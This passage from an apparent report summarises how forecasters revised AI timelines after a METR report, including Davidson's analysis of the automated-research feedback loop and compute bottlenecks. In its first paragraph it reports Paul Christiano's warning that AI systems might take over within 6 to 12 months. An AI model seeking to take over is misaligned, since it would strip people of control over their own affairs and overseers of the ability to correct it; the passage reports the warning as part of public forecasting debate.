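Many forecasters changed their predictions within two weeks, though others remained skeptical. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines dramatically and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz changed his own predictions only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

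The forecasters' large changes of mind show that they had either learned little from the earlier public evidence or put little trust in it. These changes don't make METR's estimate more certain, since most of the forecasters were reacting to the same redacted document.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agreed with people who concluded from METR's report that AI research would be fully automated sooner. He thought the report clearly supported this, because AI was already better at the work than he had realized and was improving faster. He was less sure of their other conclusion, that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. Continued acceleration requires better models to provide much more research labor, that labor to produce more research despite limited compute, and the research to produce better models again.

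Davidson thought that if AI caused the speedup, the first link was much stronger than he had believed. Someone who doubts that AI caused it must believe the third link is stronger, because the same research effort produced more progress than expected. Either way, faster progress is a reason to take the feedback loop more seriously.

He changed his mind least about the second link. More labor had roughly doubled the pace without compute limiting it, which is evidence against the strictest bottleneck models that some economists favor. But compute could still limit the pace later, especially if the best new methods work only in larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.
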